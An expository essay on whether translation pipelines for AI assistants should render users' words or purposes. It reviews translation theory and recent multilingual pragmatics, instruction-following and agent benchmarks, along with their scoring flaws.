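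Cao and colleagues found a drawback to looking for hidden meanings when they had models describe the speaker's thoughts or intentions before answering. On the purpose-written items, average accuracy rose by two to three percentage points, and literal readings fell from 79% to 73% of errors in English and from 66% to 60% in Mandarin. But the share of errors in which a model inferred the wrong hidden meaning rose from 7% to 10% in English and from 11% to 15% in Mandarin. Gemini, which had the least room to improve, became slightly less accurate overall.

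*Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) came closer to ordinary use by having models reply to messages. Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 English messages, such as a complaint that implies a request for help, and sorted them by whether the user mainly wanted information, guidance or a response to a feeling. When 51 people sorted the same messages, GPT-4o matched their most common choice on 26. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, no better than guessing among the three categories.

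Hota and Jokinen next told the models which kind of intent each message had and compared the replies with ones written without that hint. The 84 participants rated the replies written with the hint as more relevant, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of message. In a follow-up, 29 people chose those replies 67.6% of the time, but the comparison used only ten pairs, drawn from those that had received very different ratings. The models are also old now. The ratings show that people value a reply that fits their intent, but the experiment didn't test whether a model can find that intent without being told.

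The 51 people who sorted the messages didn't always agree either. On a typical message, about 72% chose the most common category, and on the most disputed one, only 43% did. They all read the messages in English, so translation didn't cause the disagreement. Hota and Jokinen warn that a system that infers what users leave unsaid may infer more than they mean to disclose, or come across as presumptuous. If the user who mentioned Ravi was only explaining why a meeting had moved, an assistant that emails him the report has misread her too.

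## Should the translator render the user's words or the user's purpose?

A model that receives the message "Ravi still doesn't have the report" has to follow either the words or the purpose behind them. In a translation pipeline, the translator makes that choice first. It could translate the message as a statement, or it could write "Please send Ravi the report" so that the model doesn't have to infer the request. Translators have argued over this choice for centuries, mostly about scripture and literature, and both sides have arguments that apply to software.

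### Equivalent words or equivalent effect

The linguist and Bible translator Eugene Nida (1964), in *Principles of Correspondence*, called the two approaches formal and dynamic equivalence. A formal translation matches the form and content of the original as closely as possible. A dynamic translation tries to give its readers the same relationship to the message that the original readers had. In Romans, for example, Paul tells his readers to greet each other with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss, perhaps with a footnote about greetings at the time. J. B. Phillips's dynamic English version has "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

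Phillips's readers know at once what to do, though they wouldn't guess that Paul mentioned a kiss. Nida expected translators to adapt a text most when its purpose is imperative, meaning it is intended to make people act. The translator then wants a version that nobody could misunderstand. A request to an AI assistant is such a text, which is a good argument for translating its purpose.

Nida also thought formal translation valid for some readers, such as linguists. Formal translators' habit of marking the words they add would be useful in a pipeline. The King James Bible, for example, italicizes words its translators added to make the English work. If a translator working from Mandarin could mark the singular in "my contact" as its own addition, an agent would have reason not to rely on it.

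*Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996) reports the translation scholar Peter Newmark's objection that Nida's theory was too considerate to readers at the author's expense. Newmark was defending expressive writing, where he preferred to be faithful to the author even if readers didn't understand. His objection seems stronger in a translation pipeline, because the author is the user, whom the service is supposed to help, and the reader is the model.

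Dynamic equivalence is also hard to apply here because a Hindi message to a chatbot has no original Hindi-speaking reader whose reaction the translator could reproduce. The translator has to imagine how a capable Hindi-speaking assistant would have responded. Nida admitted that even Bible translators can't always be sure how the first audience reacted.

### What the translation is for

The German scholar Hans Vermeer proposed that the purpose of a translation, which he called its *skopos*, should decide how to translate. In a 1989 essay reprinted in *The Translation Studies Reader*, Vermeer (2012) argues that no text has a single best translation, because different purposes call for different ones.

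Skopos theory calls for a word-for-word translation if the purpose requires one, and the purpose may even be to preserve every interpretation that the original allowed. So the theory doesn't favour the user's purpose over her words, though Vermeer complained that people kept misreading it as permission to translate freely. Under the theory, whoever orders the translation should decide what it is for and tell the translator, which Vermeer noted that clients seldom do.

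In a pipeline, the client is the developer, who might commission the translation with "Translate this into English" or with "Translate this for an assistant that can change the user's bookings, and leave open whatever she left open." The second commission would produce different English from the first. A general language model can follow it, but a program built only to translate usually has no way to accept it.

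### Conduit or mediator

Interpreters in hospitals and public offices also disagree about how much to intervene. *A conceptual and contemporary approach to the evolution of impartiality* lists four roles in order of increasing involvement: the conduit, who only passes messages on; the clarifier; the cultural broker; and the advocate, who helps one of the parties.

The best argument for treating the interpreter as a conduit is that the speaker and the listener know things the interpreter doesn't. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that the pain is "not so bad". An interpreter who thinks the patient is being brave might report severe pain. If the patient was telling the truth, the doctor may prescribe the wrong drug, and neither doctor nor patient can see why.

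The case for the mediator is that people don't communicate by words alone. Llewellyn-Jones and Lee (2013) object that professional bodies have not absorbed decades of research into how people build meaning together in conversation. They want a definition of the role that fits interpreters' actual work of interpreting dialogues.

*Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues at Apple, 2025) draws lessons for software, mainly from the literature on conference interpreting. It concludes that an interpreter should say what the speaker would have said if fluent in the other language. If a speaker says "million" and obviously means "billion", a good interpreter may silently correct it. But the interpreter should leave deliberate rudeness, bad logic and dishonesty unchanged. Even this generous view of the role doesn't let the interpreter improve on what the speaker meant.

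Rather than guess when they are unsure what the speaker meant, interpreters simplify or generalise a minor detail, ask the speaker about an important one, and admit failure if they can't ask. Sperber and colleagues wonder whether users would accept silent corrections from a machine.

Some of these habits are risky when the listener will carry out an order. Interpreters short of time may turn "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner" into "electrical appliances". A conference audience loses little from this, but a shopping assistant would no longer know what to buy.

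### What happens when the translator knows the purpose

In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) of KAIST in South Korea tested how well machine interpreters preserve more than literal meaning. They selected lines from Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean film and television subtitles that had features linguists consider hard to translate. After removing offensive material, they had 5,624 scenarios covering all 12 translation directions between the four languages.

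For each scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a description of the situation and a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about 16 on average, in three layers:

- **Semantic:** does the translation keep the facts, names and quantities?
- **Pragmatic:** does it still work as the request, refusal or apology it was, in the right tone?
- **Cultural-social:** does it show the right level of respect for this relationship and setting?

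Ten interpreter setups then translated every line. Seven were language models, and three were dedicated translation systems, including Google Translate. A small model played the recipient and replied in the target language. Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each translation by answering the checklist questions, and the translation's score was the share answered yes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the interpreters, averaged about 90%, while Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, averaged 44%. All ten setups did worse on the pragmatic layer than on the semantic one, and worse again on the cultural-social layer. The pattern held in every target language. These are averages across the ten setups, with similar questions grouped together:

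| Layer | Into Arabic | Into Bengali | Into Indonesian | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 69.9% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Pragmatic | 56.8% | 71.7% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Cultural-social | 51.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 55.6% |

The real decline is probably smaller than this. Eleven native speakers of the target languages checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 75.4% of them. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. Adjusting for this difference would raise the overall scores by 12 to 19 points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean and by about 2 in Arabic. The semantic layer would gain least in each language. However, the native speakers were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the original line.

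Haznitrama and Oh also varied the brief, meaning the instructions that the translator works from. Seven language models each translated about 1,090 of the most difficult scenarios under four briefs:

| Brief | Instructions to the translator | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Stay close to the wording, and don't adapt the tone or add explanations | 36.4% |
| Literal with context | The same, plus a description of the conversation | 40.3% |
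| Purpose-aware | The context, plus the purpose, audience, tone and similar requirements | 49.0% |
| Cultural | Convey the intent and effect and explain what is implicit, with notes on the two languages and cultures | 51.3% |

Telling the translator the situation raised the score by about four points, and instructing it to translate for a purpose added almost nine more. The cultural brief produced a small average gain, but its effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fell from 55.1% to 45.9%. Flash Lite's result is hard to interpret because the researchers chose some of the difficult scenarios from those it had failed. Tiny Aya scored between 26% and 30% whatever the brief, so purpose-driven translation may do little for a service that can only afford a small translator.

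The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the literal brief, which prohibited changes of tone, because more than 80% of the checklist questions in the full benchmark were about tone, function or social fit. Some of the improvement therefore shows only that models follow instructions. The model that wrote the checklists also had the cultural notes, which gave the cultural brief an advantage. The later briefs were longer, and the researchers didn't test whether length alone made a difference.

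The researchers ran the strongest checks on the judge, Gemini. It caught 81% of the errors they planted in translations, and it didn't favour its own translations over other models'. The simulated recipients were less convincing. The Bengali one broke character in 7% to 13% of its replies, for example by saying it couldn't discuss illegal activity, but leaving out those replies changed the scores by less than a point.

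More importantly for a translation pipeline, the study is about scripted screen dialogue between people. A Korean listener may take offence at the wrong honorific, but an assistant reading an English request won't. The social mistakes that lower these scores may therefore matter less in translating the user's request than in translating the assistant's answer. However, an assistant can act on a mistranslated request, for example by deleting a file, before anyone notices the error.

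### Why the usual scores missed the failures

One of the benchmark's Indonesian lines tells someone called Zhiya that nobody can change the past. Google Translate's Korean version scored in the top quarter, with 0.895, on CometKiwi, a program that estimates translation quality by comparing the translation with the source, without a human reference. But it passed only 2 of its 23 checklist questions, because it sounded cold when the line should have been warm.

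Haznitrama and Oh scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations with four automatic metrics, and the scores often disagreed with the checklist results. In the top quarter of each metric's ranking, between 10% and 12% of translations passed no more than 60% of their checklist items. In the bottom quarter, between 62% and 70% passed at least 90%, so a developer who discarded the lowest-scoring translations would mostly be discarding good ones.

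The metrics mainly reward fidelity to the source. That works for separating bad translation systems from good ones, since bad systems get the basic meaning wrong. When a system gets nearly all the basic meaning right, its remaining errors are mostly in tone and purpose. The metrics can then give a stiff literal translation a high score, and they may penalize an adapted one for departing from the source. For the two strongest interpreters, the metrics barely correlated with the checklist scores.

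The metrics that rely on a language model used the same Gemini judge as the checklists. So when the judge had to answer specific questions about the situation, it found failures that it missed when looking for translation errors in general.

### Translating the answer for the person who reads it

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) also supports purpose-driven translation, in this case out of English, the direction needed to return an assistant's English answer to the user. Models translated English sentences with or without a short instruction about the audience, tone and purpose. Without the instruction, a Gemma model translated "I am glad that you agree" into French with the formal *vous*. When told that the sentence was a sarcastic message between friends, it used the informal *tu* and sounded like a friend.

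A judge model gave each translation separate scores out of 100 for preserving the meaning and for suiting the purpose. In five languages, instructions improved the translations of models with at least 12 billion parameters by an average of 2.6 points on meaning and 10.2 on suitability. In a test of more than 50 languages, instructions helped Gemma 3 27B in all but one. Suitability rose most for conversation, by 16.5 points, and by only 2.5 for how-to texts. Some gain in suitability was to be expected, since the judge scored every translation against the instruction, even when the translating model had never seen it, but the gain in meaning is harder to explain that way.

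Standard metrics were again misleading. When the translator had instructions, scores fell in all five languages on both XCOMET, a relative of CometKiwi, and chrF++, which counts matching strings of letters.

Instructions can make a translator fail badly if the model is too small for the job. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma failed completely on 45.5% of the Javanese sentences with instructions, compared with 7.0% without them. It often wrote Indonesian instead, and sometimes it answered a question instead of translating it. In a pipeline, answering the question would mean the translator had replied in place of the assistant. Extra training on a larger model's translations reduced the failure rate to 4.0%.

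Few users will write a brief, so Merx and colleagues also had models write briefs from the surrounding paragraph. These briefs achieved up to 80% of the improvement in suitability that human-checked briefs did. Giving the model only the paragraph helped much less and sometimes did harm. However, a model's brief is a guess about the user's purpose and can be wrong.

All the source texts were in English, whose grammar shows little about the relationship between speaker and listener. Merx and colleagues suggest that translation from English may therefore benefit more from instructions than translation from languages whose grammar marks that relationship. A pipeline translating a Korean request into English starts from a language that does mark it. Haznitrama and Oh didn't include English, and neither study measured what happens when a model acts on a purpose-driven translation of a request.

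### One hint, two translators and two models

Suppose a Hindi speaker has an assistant that can change travel bookings, and her mother has a ticket for the six o'clock train. She writes, in Hindi, that the six o'clock train will be difficult for her mother. She may want a later train, or to keep this one and have someone help her mother at the station. Assume that 70% of people who write this want the later train and 30% want the help, and that anyone who wants a later train is happy with the next one.

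| | Literal model | Intent-reading model |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal translator:** "The six o'clock train will be difficult for my mother." | Says it is sorry to hear that and changes nothing | Sees that she probably wants something, but that it could be either of two things, and asks |
| **Purpose-driven translator:** "Please move my mother to a later train." | Books the next train, which is right 70% of the time | Books a later train and may also guess at what lies behind the request, so it is right 70% of the time at most |

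If both the translator and the model are literal, the user gets nothing done, but she can see that and write again. If the model instead tries to work out her intent, asking her one question should be enough to clarify it, provided the question and her reply are translated accurately.

The purpose-driven translation is a clear English instruction, but it omits the words "difficult for my mother", which might have suggested a wheelchair. Even an excellent model therefore has no reason to think of one or ask. The user can find out from the confirmation that the assistant changed the ticket, but by then she may have lost the original seat.

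The intent-reading model can also add a mistake of its own. It might decide that someone who wants a later train for her mother must dislike early starts, and book the afternoon train. If the translator's guess is wrong and the model can't detect it, the chance of a correct result is

P(correct) = P(translator guesses right) × P(model guesses right, given that the translator did)

If the model overreaches like this in 10% of the cases where the translator was right, both are right in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases. Even if each were right 90% of the time, both would be right in only 81% of cases. A model given a literal translation has to guess only once, and it can check the ticket and the timetable first.

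A purpose-driven translator can still be worth having if the model is very literal. It raises the share of correct bookings from zero to 70%, but the other 30% are wrong. If a correct booking is worth *b* to the user and a wrong one costs her *c*, this is an improvement when 0.7*b* > 0.3*c*, meaning that a wrong booking costs less than about 2.3 times what a correct one is worth. A ticket that she can change back for free probably meets that condition, but a non-refundable one may not.

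The case for translating the user's purpose is much stronger when the hidden meaning comes from a convention of the language. The Hindi-speaking dinner guest who wrote "Let's see, I'll try" was politely declining, so "I probably can't come" would be a better translation for an English-reading model. The translator has the original Hindi, and a good one can interpret the phrase as Hindi speakers do.

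In the train example, the meaning depends on the mother and the booking, which the model can check more easily. The interpreters' rule of saying what the speaker would have said in the other language separates the two cases fairly well. A fluent English speaker might well have hinted about the train in the same way but would have declined the dinner more plainly.

A developer could instruct the translator to make conventional meanings explicit and leave hints implicit, but the translator would sometimes have trouble telling the two apart. "The kitchen is a mess" may be an order in one household and a complaint in another, and the translator often has only that sentence to judge by.

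## What do instruction-following benchmarks show across languages?

Judging whether a model understood a hint about a train takes a person, or another model that might be wrong. So researchers comparing models across many languages have mostly used verifiable constraints, which are instructions that a program can check were followed, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

Most of these tests are based on IFEval, an English benchmark from Google. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, with 541 prompts that each contain one or more of 25 types of constraint.

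### One prompt, four scores

Suppose a prompt reads: "Write an email thanking Asha for the party. Use at most 50 words, and end with: P.S. I do like the cake." The postscript is one of Zhou and colleagues' examples. A model writes a 45-word email with the right postscript, but puts "I do like the cake" between double asterisks, a common way to mark bold text.

Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The answer meets the length requirement but not the ending requirement, because the asterisks interrupt the required phrase. Loose scoring allows for such minor differences by also checking edited versions of the answer. The program tries every combination of three edits, including none: removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), and deleting the last line. This makes eight versions, and a constraint counts as met if any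 of them meets it.

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model met every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints it met. For this one email, the four scores are:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 0 of 1 = 0% | 1 of 1 = 100% |
| Instruction-level | 1 of 2 = 50% | 2 of 2 = 100% |

The differences between strict and loose scoring are smaller over the whole benchmark. In November 2023, GPT-4 had a prompt-level accuracy of 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. Its instruction-level accuracy was 83.6% under strict scoring and 85.4% under loose scoring.

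Loose scoring can also pass wrong answers, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because an email that is too long may fit the limit once its first line is removed. Their formula is even more lenient because it tests each constraint separately. For example, a 54-word email that ends correctly with the six-word postscript on its own line is too long, but deleting the last line leaves 48 words. The shortened version passes the length check and the original passes the ending check, so the email gets full marks although no version meets both constraints.

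### What goes wrong when a program translates the test

The cheapest way to get a test in another language is to machine-translate the English prompts. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) describes doing this with DeepL for a Finnish model. It reports results on 510 prompts, after the removal of 31 that call for an answer in a language other than English.

Finnish has capital letters, but Hindi and Chinese don't, so an instruction to answer only in capitals makes no sense in either language unless the answer is in English. The original test didn't need to include an instruction to answer in English, because a model normally answers in the language of the prompt. Translating the prompt into Hindi removes this unstated requirement, which is specification loss within the test itself.

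Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, dealt with this by putting "Respond in English" in front of such prompts before translating them. Most of them work at AI4Bharat, the centre that trained Jugalbandi's speech and translation models, and their benchmark covers 14 South Asian languages. They also published examples of what their translator did to IFEval's prompts in Hindi:

- A prompt for a funny haiku required the keywords "mom" and "mother". Both became *maa*, so the Hindi prompt required the same word twice.
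- A prompt said to finish with "Is there anything else I can help with?" and to put no other words after "with". The Hindi version of the phrase contains no word for "with", but the prompt still prohibited anything after it.
- A user wanted a Chinese sentence in German, without the word *heute* ("today"). The translator turned both the Chinese sentence and *heute* into Hindi.
- A prompt asked for a short summary of a passage on quantum physics. Only the passage came through, without the request.

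In the German example, a checker that still has *heute* on its list will fail a model that obeyed the prompt it received. If the list has the Hindi word instead, almost any German answer will pass.

Keywords cause trouble because they appear in both the prompt and the checker's settings, and the two translations can differ. A translator might use the word for a chef when "cook" appears alone, but the word for preparing food when it appears in a full sentence. A model that uses the word in its prompt then fails the check. To avoid this, Jayakumar and colleagues translated the keywords first, inserted them into the English prompts, translated the result and had a program check that the keywords were still there. Native speakers still corrected 61 of 200 keyword entries in Sanskrit, compared with 9 in Hindi and 5 in Urdu.

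The researchers repaired or dropped the prompts with known errors, which left 490 of the original 541. The native speakers then rejected up to 50 more per language, with the most in Assamese. The researchers compared languages using the 321 prompts that were correct in all 14.

Even when an instruction is translated correctly, the program that checks whether a model followed it may need to change. Requiring an answer to start with a particular word can make the answer ungrammatical in a language with a different word order. Software that counts English words and sentences may miscount Hindi ones, so Jayakumar and colleagues replaced it with a library for Indian languages. A checker may also need to recognize Bengali digits and the wider punctuation marks used in Chinese and Japanese, which a program treats as different characters from the English ones.

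### How much does machine translation lower the scores?

In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) adapted the 541 IFEval prompts to 30 languages. They translated the prompts and also localised them, changing the text to fit the conventions of each language and place. A story about a child's Thanksgiving could become one about Diwali, and an instruction to write in capitals could change or disappear. For five languages they also kept a plain machine-translated version, so they could test the same models on both.

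Their abstract puts the effect at 7 to 22%, with machine-translated prompts making models look worse than they are. Jayakumar and colleagues repeat that figure. But the detailed results in the same paper, averaged over 25 models, show a smaller and less regular effect:

| | Prompt-level, machine-translated | Prompt-level, localised | Instruction-level, machine-translated | Instruction-level, localised |
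|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 48.8% | 51.3% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Malay | 57.4% | 56.3% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| Spanish | 64.6% | 63.3% | 73.7% | 81.4% |
| Yoruba | 19.8% | 22.1% | 34.2% | 36.3% |

In nine of the ten comparisons the averages differ by less than three points, and in three of them the machine-translated version scores higher. The exception is Spanish, where localisation raised one measure by almost eight points but slightly lowered the other. Individual models vary more. In Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points higher on the localised prompts, while GPT-4o scored 5.1 points lower.

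The localised prompts also had new topics and human corrections, so even these differences don't isolate the translator's mistakes. A developer should probably distrust a machine-translated benchmark because of errors like the ones in Hindi, but can't safely correct a score by adding 7 to 22% to it.

The models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, with 90.3% in English and 62.3% in Yoruba.

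### What models of 2026 score

IndicIFEval has results for newer systems. These are prompt-level scores under loose scoring, on the 321 prompts that were correct in every language:

| | English | Hindi | Sanskrit | Average of the 14 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 91.0% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9% | 88.8% | 70.1% | 79.8% |
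| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 85.0% | 64.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 53.6% | 32.4% | 38.2% |

The strongest models lose only a few points outside English, but a small model chosen to save money may lose more than half its accuracy. Gemma 3 27B beat every other downloadable model tested, including larger Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Letting Alibaba's Qwen3 models reason before answering added roughly five to eight points.

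*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a wider test, with 795 prompts in each of 23 languages and 47 types of constraint. A program checks constraints such as length, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges others, such as tone. The scores are called loose and strict, as in IFEval, but are defined differently. The loose score gives partial credit, while the strict score counts anything less than full compliance as zero. For example, four answers that earn 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 have a loose score of 50% and a strict score of 25%.

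The models in that study were also from 2024 or earlier, but Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026 has scores for later ones:

| | IFEval (English) | MaXIFE (23 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4 | 84.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 | 79.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 72.8 |

The best and worst of these models are four points apart on the English test but almost 16 points apart on MaXIFE, where Kimi falls from second place to last. English scores would therefore have been a poor guide to choosing among them for users of other languages. The averages don't show whether Kimi was somewhat weaker everywhere or failed badly in a few languages. Alibaba also makes two of the six models, so it had a stake in the results.

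### Reading the instruction or writing the answer

A model that fails a Kyrgyz prompt may have misread the instruction, or it may have understood it but been unable to write the answer in Kyrgyz. Translating the request into English removes the first problem and leaves the translator to put the answer into Kyrgyz.

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo instructions in English while still requiring answers in the other language. Its score rose from 31.5% to 52.7% in low-resource languages, but only from 68.0% to 68.6% in high-resource languages. On those figures, misreading accounts for more than half of the 36-point gap between the two groups. The results probably overstate the benefit for other models, because the researchers chose GPT-3.5 for the full experiment after English instructions helped it most in a small trial.

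*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the reading step more cleanly. Every model translated texts under constraints, such as using a company's preferred terms or keeping a data file's structure intact. For each task, the source text and target language stayed fixed, while the instruction appeared in seven languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. For example, a model might have to translate an English product description into Japanese, following instructions in Korean.

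The score is the product of the hard constraints, each worth 0 or 1, and the average for soft constraints such as style. A translation that uses the required terms, keeps the file intact and gets 4 out of 5 for style would score 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, but missing one required term would reduce that to 0.

The average model's scores differed by about five points between the best and worst instruction languages. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, scored 0.47 with English instructions and 0.36 with Korean ones on tasks with a single constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.90 and 0.93 in all seven languages, and its scores varied even less on tasks with several constraints. A strong model apparently follows instructions about equally well in any of these languages. But all seven have a great deal of text online, so the result may not extend to languages with less, such as Kyrgyz or Marathi.

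Jayakumar and colleagues found that on constraints such as answering in English capitals, models did 28 points worse with Hindi prompts than with English ones, compared with 11 to 16 points worse on other kinds of constraint. Models write English better than any other language, so even in Hindi, the problem here seems to be reading the prompt rather than writing the answer. Some models answered in Hindi, and others switched to English but didn't use capitals.

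Sun and colleagues' results also bear on the translator in a pipeline. On single-constraint tasks, Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 70 out of 100 for translation quality but only 41 for following the instructions. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 80 and 73. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the larger model improved far more on instruction following than on translation quality. A developer who tells a small translator to leave "contact or contacts" open may therefore get good English that doesn't follow the instruction.

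### Three sources of a low score

The model isn't always to blame for a low score. The translated prompt may be faulty, or the checker may reject a good answer. A little arithmetic gives an idea of how much this could matter. If a share *b* of the prompts in some language is so badly broken that no model can pass them, and a model passes a share *a* of the sound ones, then

score = (1 − *b*) × *a*

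Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.3% in English and averaged 90.0% in the South Asian languages. If 5.6% of the translated prompts were broken, its score would drop to 0.944 × 95.3% ≈ 90.0% even if it followed instructions equally well in those languages. Native speakers checked the prompts, but each language had only one checker, who could have missed a few broken ones.

The best score in a language also limits how many prompts can be broken in this way. GPT-5 passed 92.8% of the Hindi prompts, so at most 7.2% were impossible. Even if 7.2% were, Llama 3.1 8B should have scored about 76% in Hindi, given its 81.6% in English. It scored 53.6%, so about 22 points of its 28-point gap are probably due to the model rather than the prompts. Large gaps in small models are good evidence that they are weak in the language, but gaps of a few points in the best models could be due to flaws in the test.

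Checkers can produce misleading patterns too. Jayakumar and colleagues found that models were much better at avoiding a prohibited word than at including a required one, and suggested that models struggle to produce a word's exact form. But in many languages, a word's form changes with its role in the sentence. The Hindi word for "boy" is *larka*, which becomes *larke* in "the boy's book". A checker that looks only for *larka* will fail a model that writes *larke* when told to include the word, and will pass a model that writes *larke* when told to avoid it. Such a checker would make avoiding words look easier than including them even if models were equally good at both. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by having a second model re-examine answers that failed the exact match on a required term.

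To avoid translated English, Jayakumar and colleagues built IndicIFEval's other set of prompts by taking passages from texts in each language and having Gemini 2.5 write prompts that those passages would satisfy. GPT-5 scored highest on this set, at 75.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.6%, slightly below Llama 3.1 8B at 64.1%, although it had beaten Llama by 52 points on the translated prompts. It seems unlikely that the small Llama model follows instructions better in these languages. One possible reason for Gemini's lower score is that some prompts require a word exactly two or four times, and a model that writes a longer answer has more chances to use it too many times.

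### What a high score leaves out

A response can pass every check and still be useless to the person who asked. Suppose a mother writes a note in Hindi asking for a message to her son's school, in at most 50 words and including the word "fever". She means that he will be absent tomorrow, but she writes *kal*, which can mean either "tomorrow" or "yesterday", and leaves out the verb that would show which. The translator guesses "yesterday", and the model writes a 40-word apology for yesterday's absence that mentions the fever. The message meets both constraints but doesn't tell the school that the boy will be away tomorrow.

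The mother may not even get the length she asked for. These benchmarks check the text the model wrote, but in a pipeline the user reads a translation of that text, and 50 English words seldom become exactly 50 Hindi words.

The tests can also penalise helpfulness. When prompts in English required an answer in another language, Gemma models often added a translation or pronunciation in brackets. Jayakumar and colleagues say that these additions help human readers but break the rule against using any other language, so they lowered the models' scores. Whether the lower scores are fair depends on why the user wanted the text, since someone learning Tamil might welcome the additions but someone printing a Tamil poster would have to remove them.

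In one of Zeng and colleagues' Chinese prompts, a user asks for a joke in Swahili that includes the words "Thursday" and "merge", which the prompt quotes in Chinese. Taken literally, the request is impossible, because an answer entirely in Swahili can't contain Chinese words. GPT-4o told a recognisable joke about Thursday and Friday, but in Chinese, and the researchers marked it wrong. They marked Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B correct, though its answer, a Swahili sentence about "a place where we stay to merge the misfortunes of Saturday and Thursday", isn't much of a joke.

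These scores measure literal compliance, which is useful to know because a model that can't keep to a word limit in Marathi is unlikely to manage subtler requests. But a high score is weak evidence that a model serves Marathi speakers well.

Some benchmarks also enforce requirements that the prompt doesn't state. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, describes an IFEval-style Arabic test that scores an answer zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, however many explicit constraints it meets. But these unstated requirements are the same for every prompt, so the test can't show whether a model worked out what a particular user wanted.

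The pragmatics benchmarks for Indian languages and Mandarin do test whether a model understands what the speaker meant, mostly with multiple-choice questions. To score intent in ordinary use, a benchmark would need a record of what each user wanted, separate from the prompt, and someone would have to grade the model's answer against it. Haznitrama and Oh's checklists for film dialogue come close, but they are for grading translations of what someone said, not a model's response to it.

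## What goes wrong when an agent acts on a translated request?

Tests of agents provide some of the evidence that instruction-following benchmarks lack. Test designers specify in advance what the agent should change, such as which message it should send or which event it should delete. A program then compares this with what the agent did, so an agent that deletes the wrong event gets no credit for a fluent reply.

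### A simulated phone in eleven languages

The contact-deletion task is one of 640 that Caciolai and colleagues at Meta adapted from GAIA2, an English benchmark. The agent works in a simulated phone containing an invented person's emails, calendar and contacts. The tasks are divided equally into four types. In search tasks the agent finds information, and in execution tasks it makes a series of changes, such as saving 13 apartments and emailing a broker their average price. In adaptability tasks it must respond to a change partway through. In ambiguity tasks the request is unclear, and the agent should ask the user to clarify.

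Such a task is harder to translate than a question because the request has to match the phone. If the request mentions a conversation called "Weekend plans" and the translator words that title differently in the messaging app, no agent can find it. The researchers used Google's Gemma 4 31B as the translator and worked in this order:

1. Translate the text inside the apps, such as emails and event titles.
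2. List the names and phrases that recur, with one fixed translation for each.
3. Translate the request and the text of the expected actions, using the list.
4. Look for leftover English in the finished task and replace it from the list.

The researchers left identifiers and timestamps unchanged, so the checking program could still check whether the agent had deleted the right event, even if its title had changed. The program uses a judge model to mark free text, such as an email the agent wrote. The judge's original instructions gave only English examples, which could lead it to reject a correct email in Hindi, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. They then had the judge mark translated versions of 153 recorded runs. Its agreement with human verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.97 in English and between 0.89 and 0.97 in the other ten languages. People had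 marked only the English versions, so this shows that translation rarely changed the judge's verdicts.

### How far the scores fell

Each agent attempted every task three times per language, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| | All tasks, English | All tasks, other ten | Gap in points | Ambiguity tasks, English | Ambiguity tasks, other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 | 71.6% | 59.7% |
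| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 41.4% | 31.8% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 42.8% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 36.9% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 30.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 23.1% | 13.6% |

Every agent did worse outside English, and the drops were largest in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. All three have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation.

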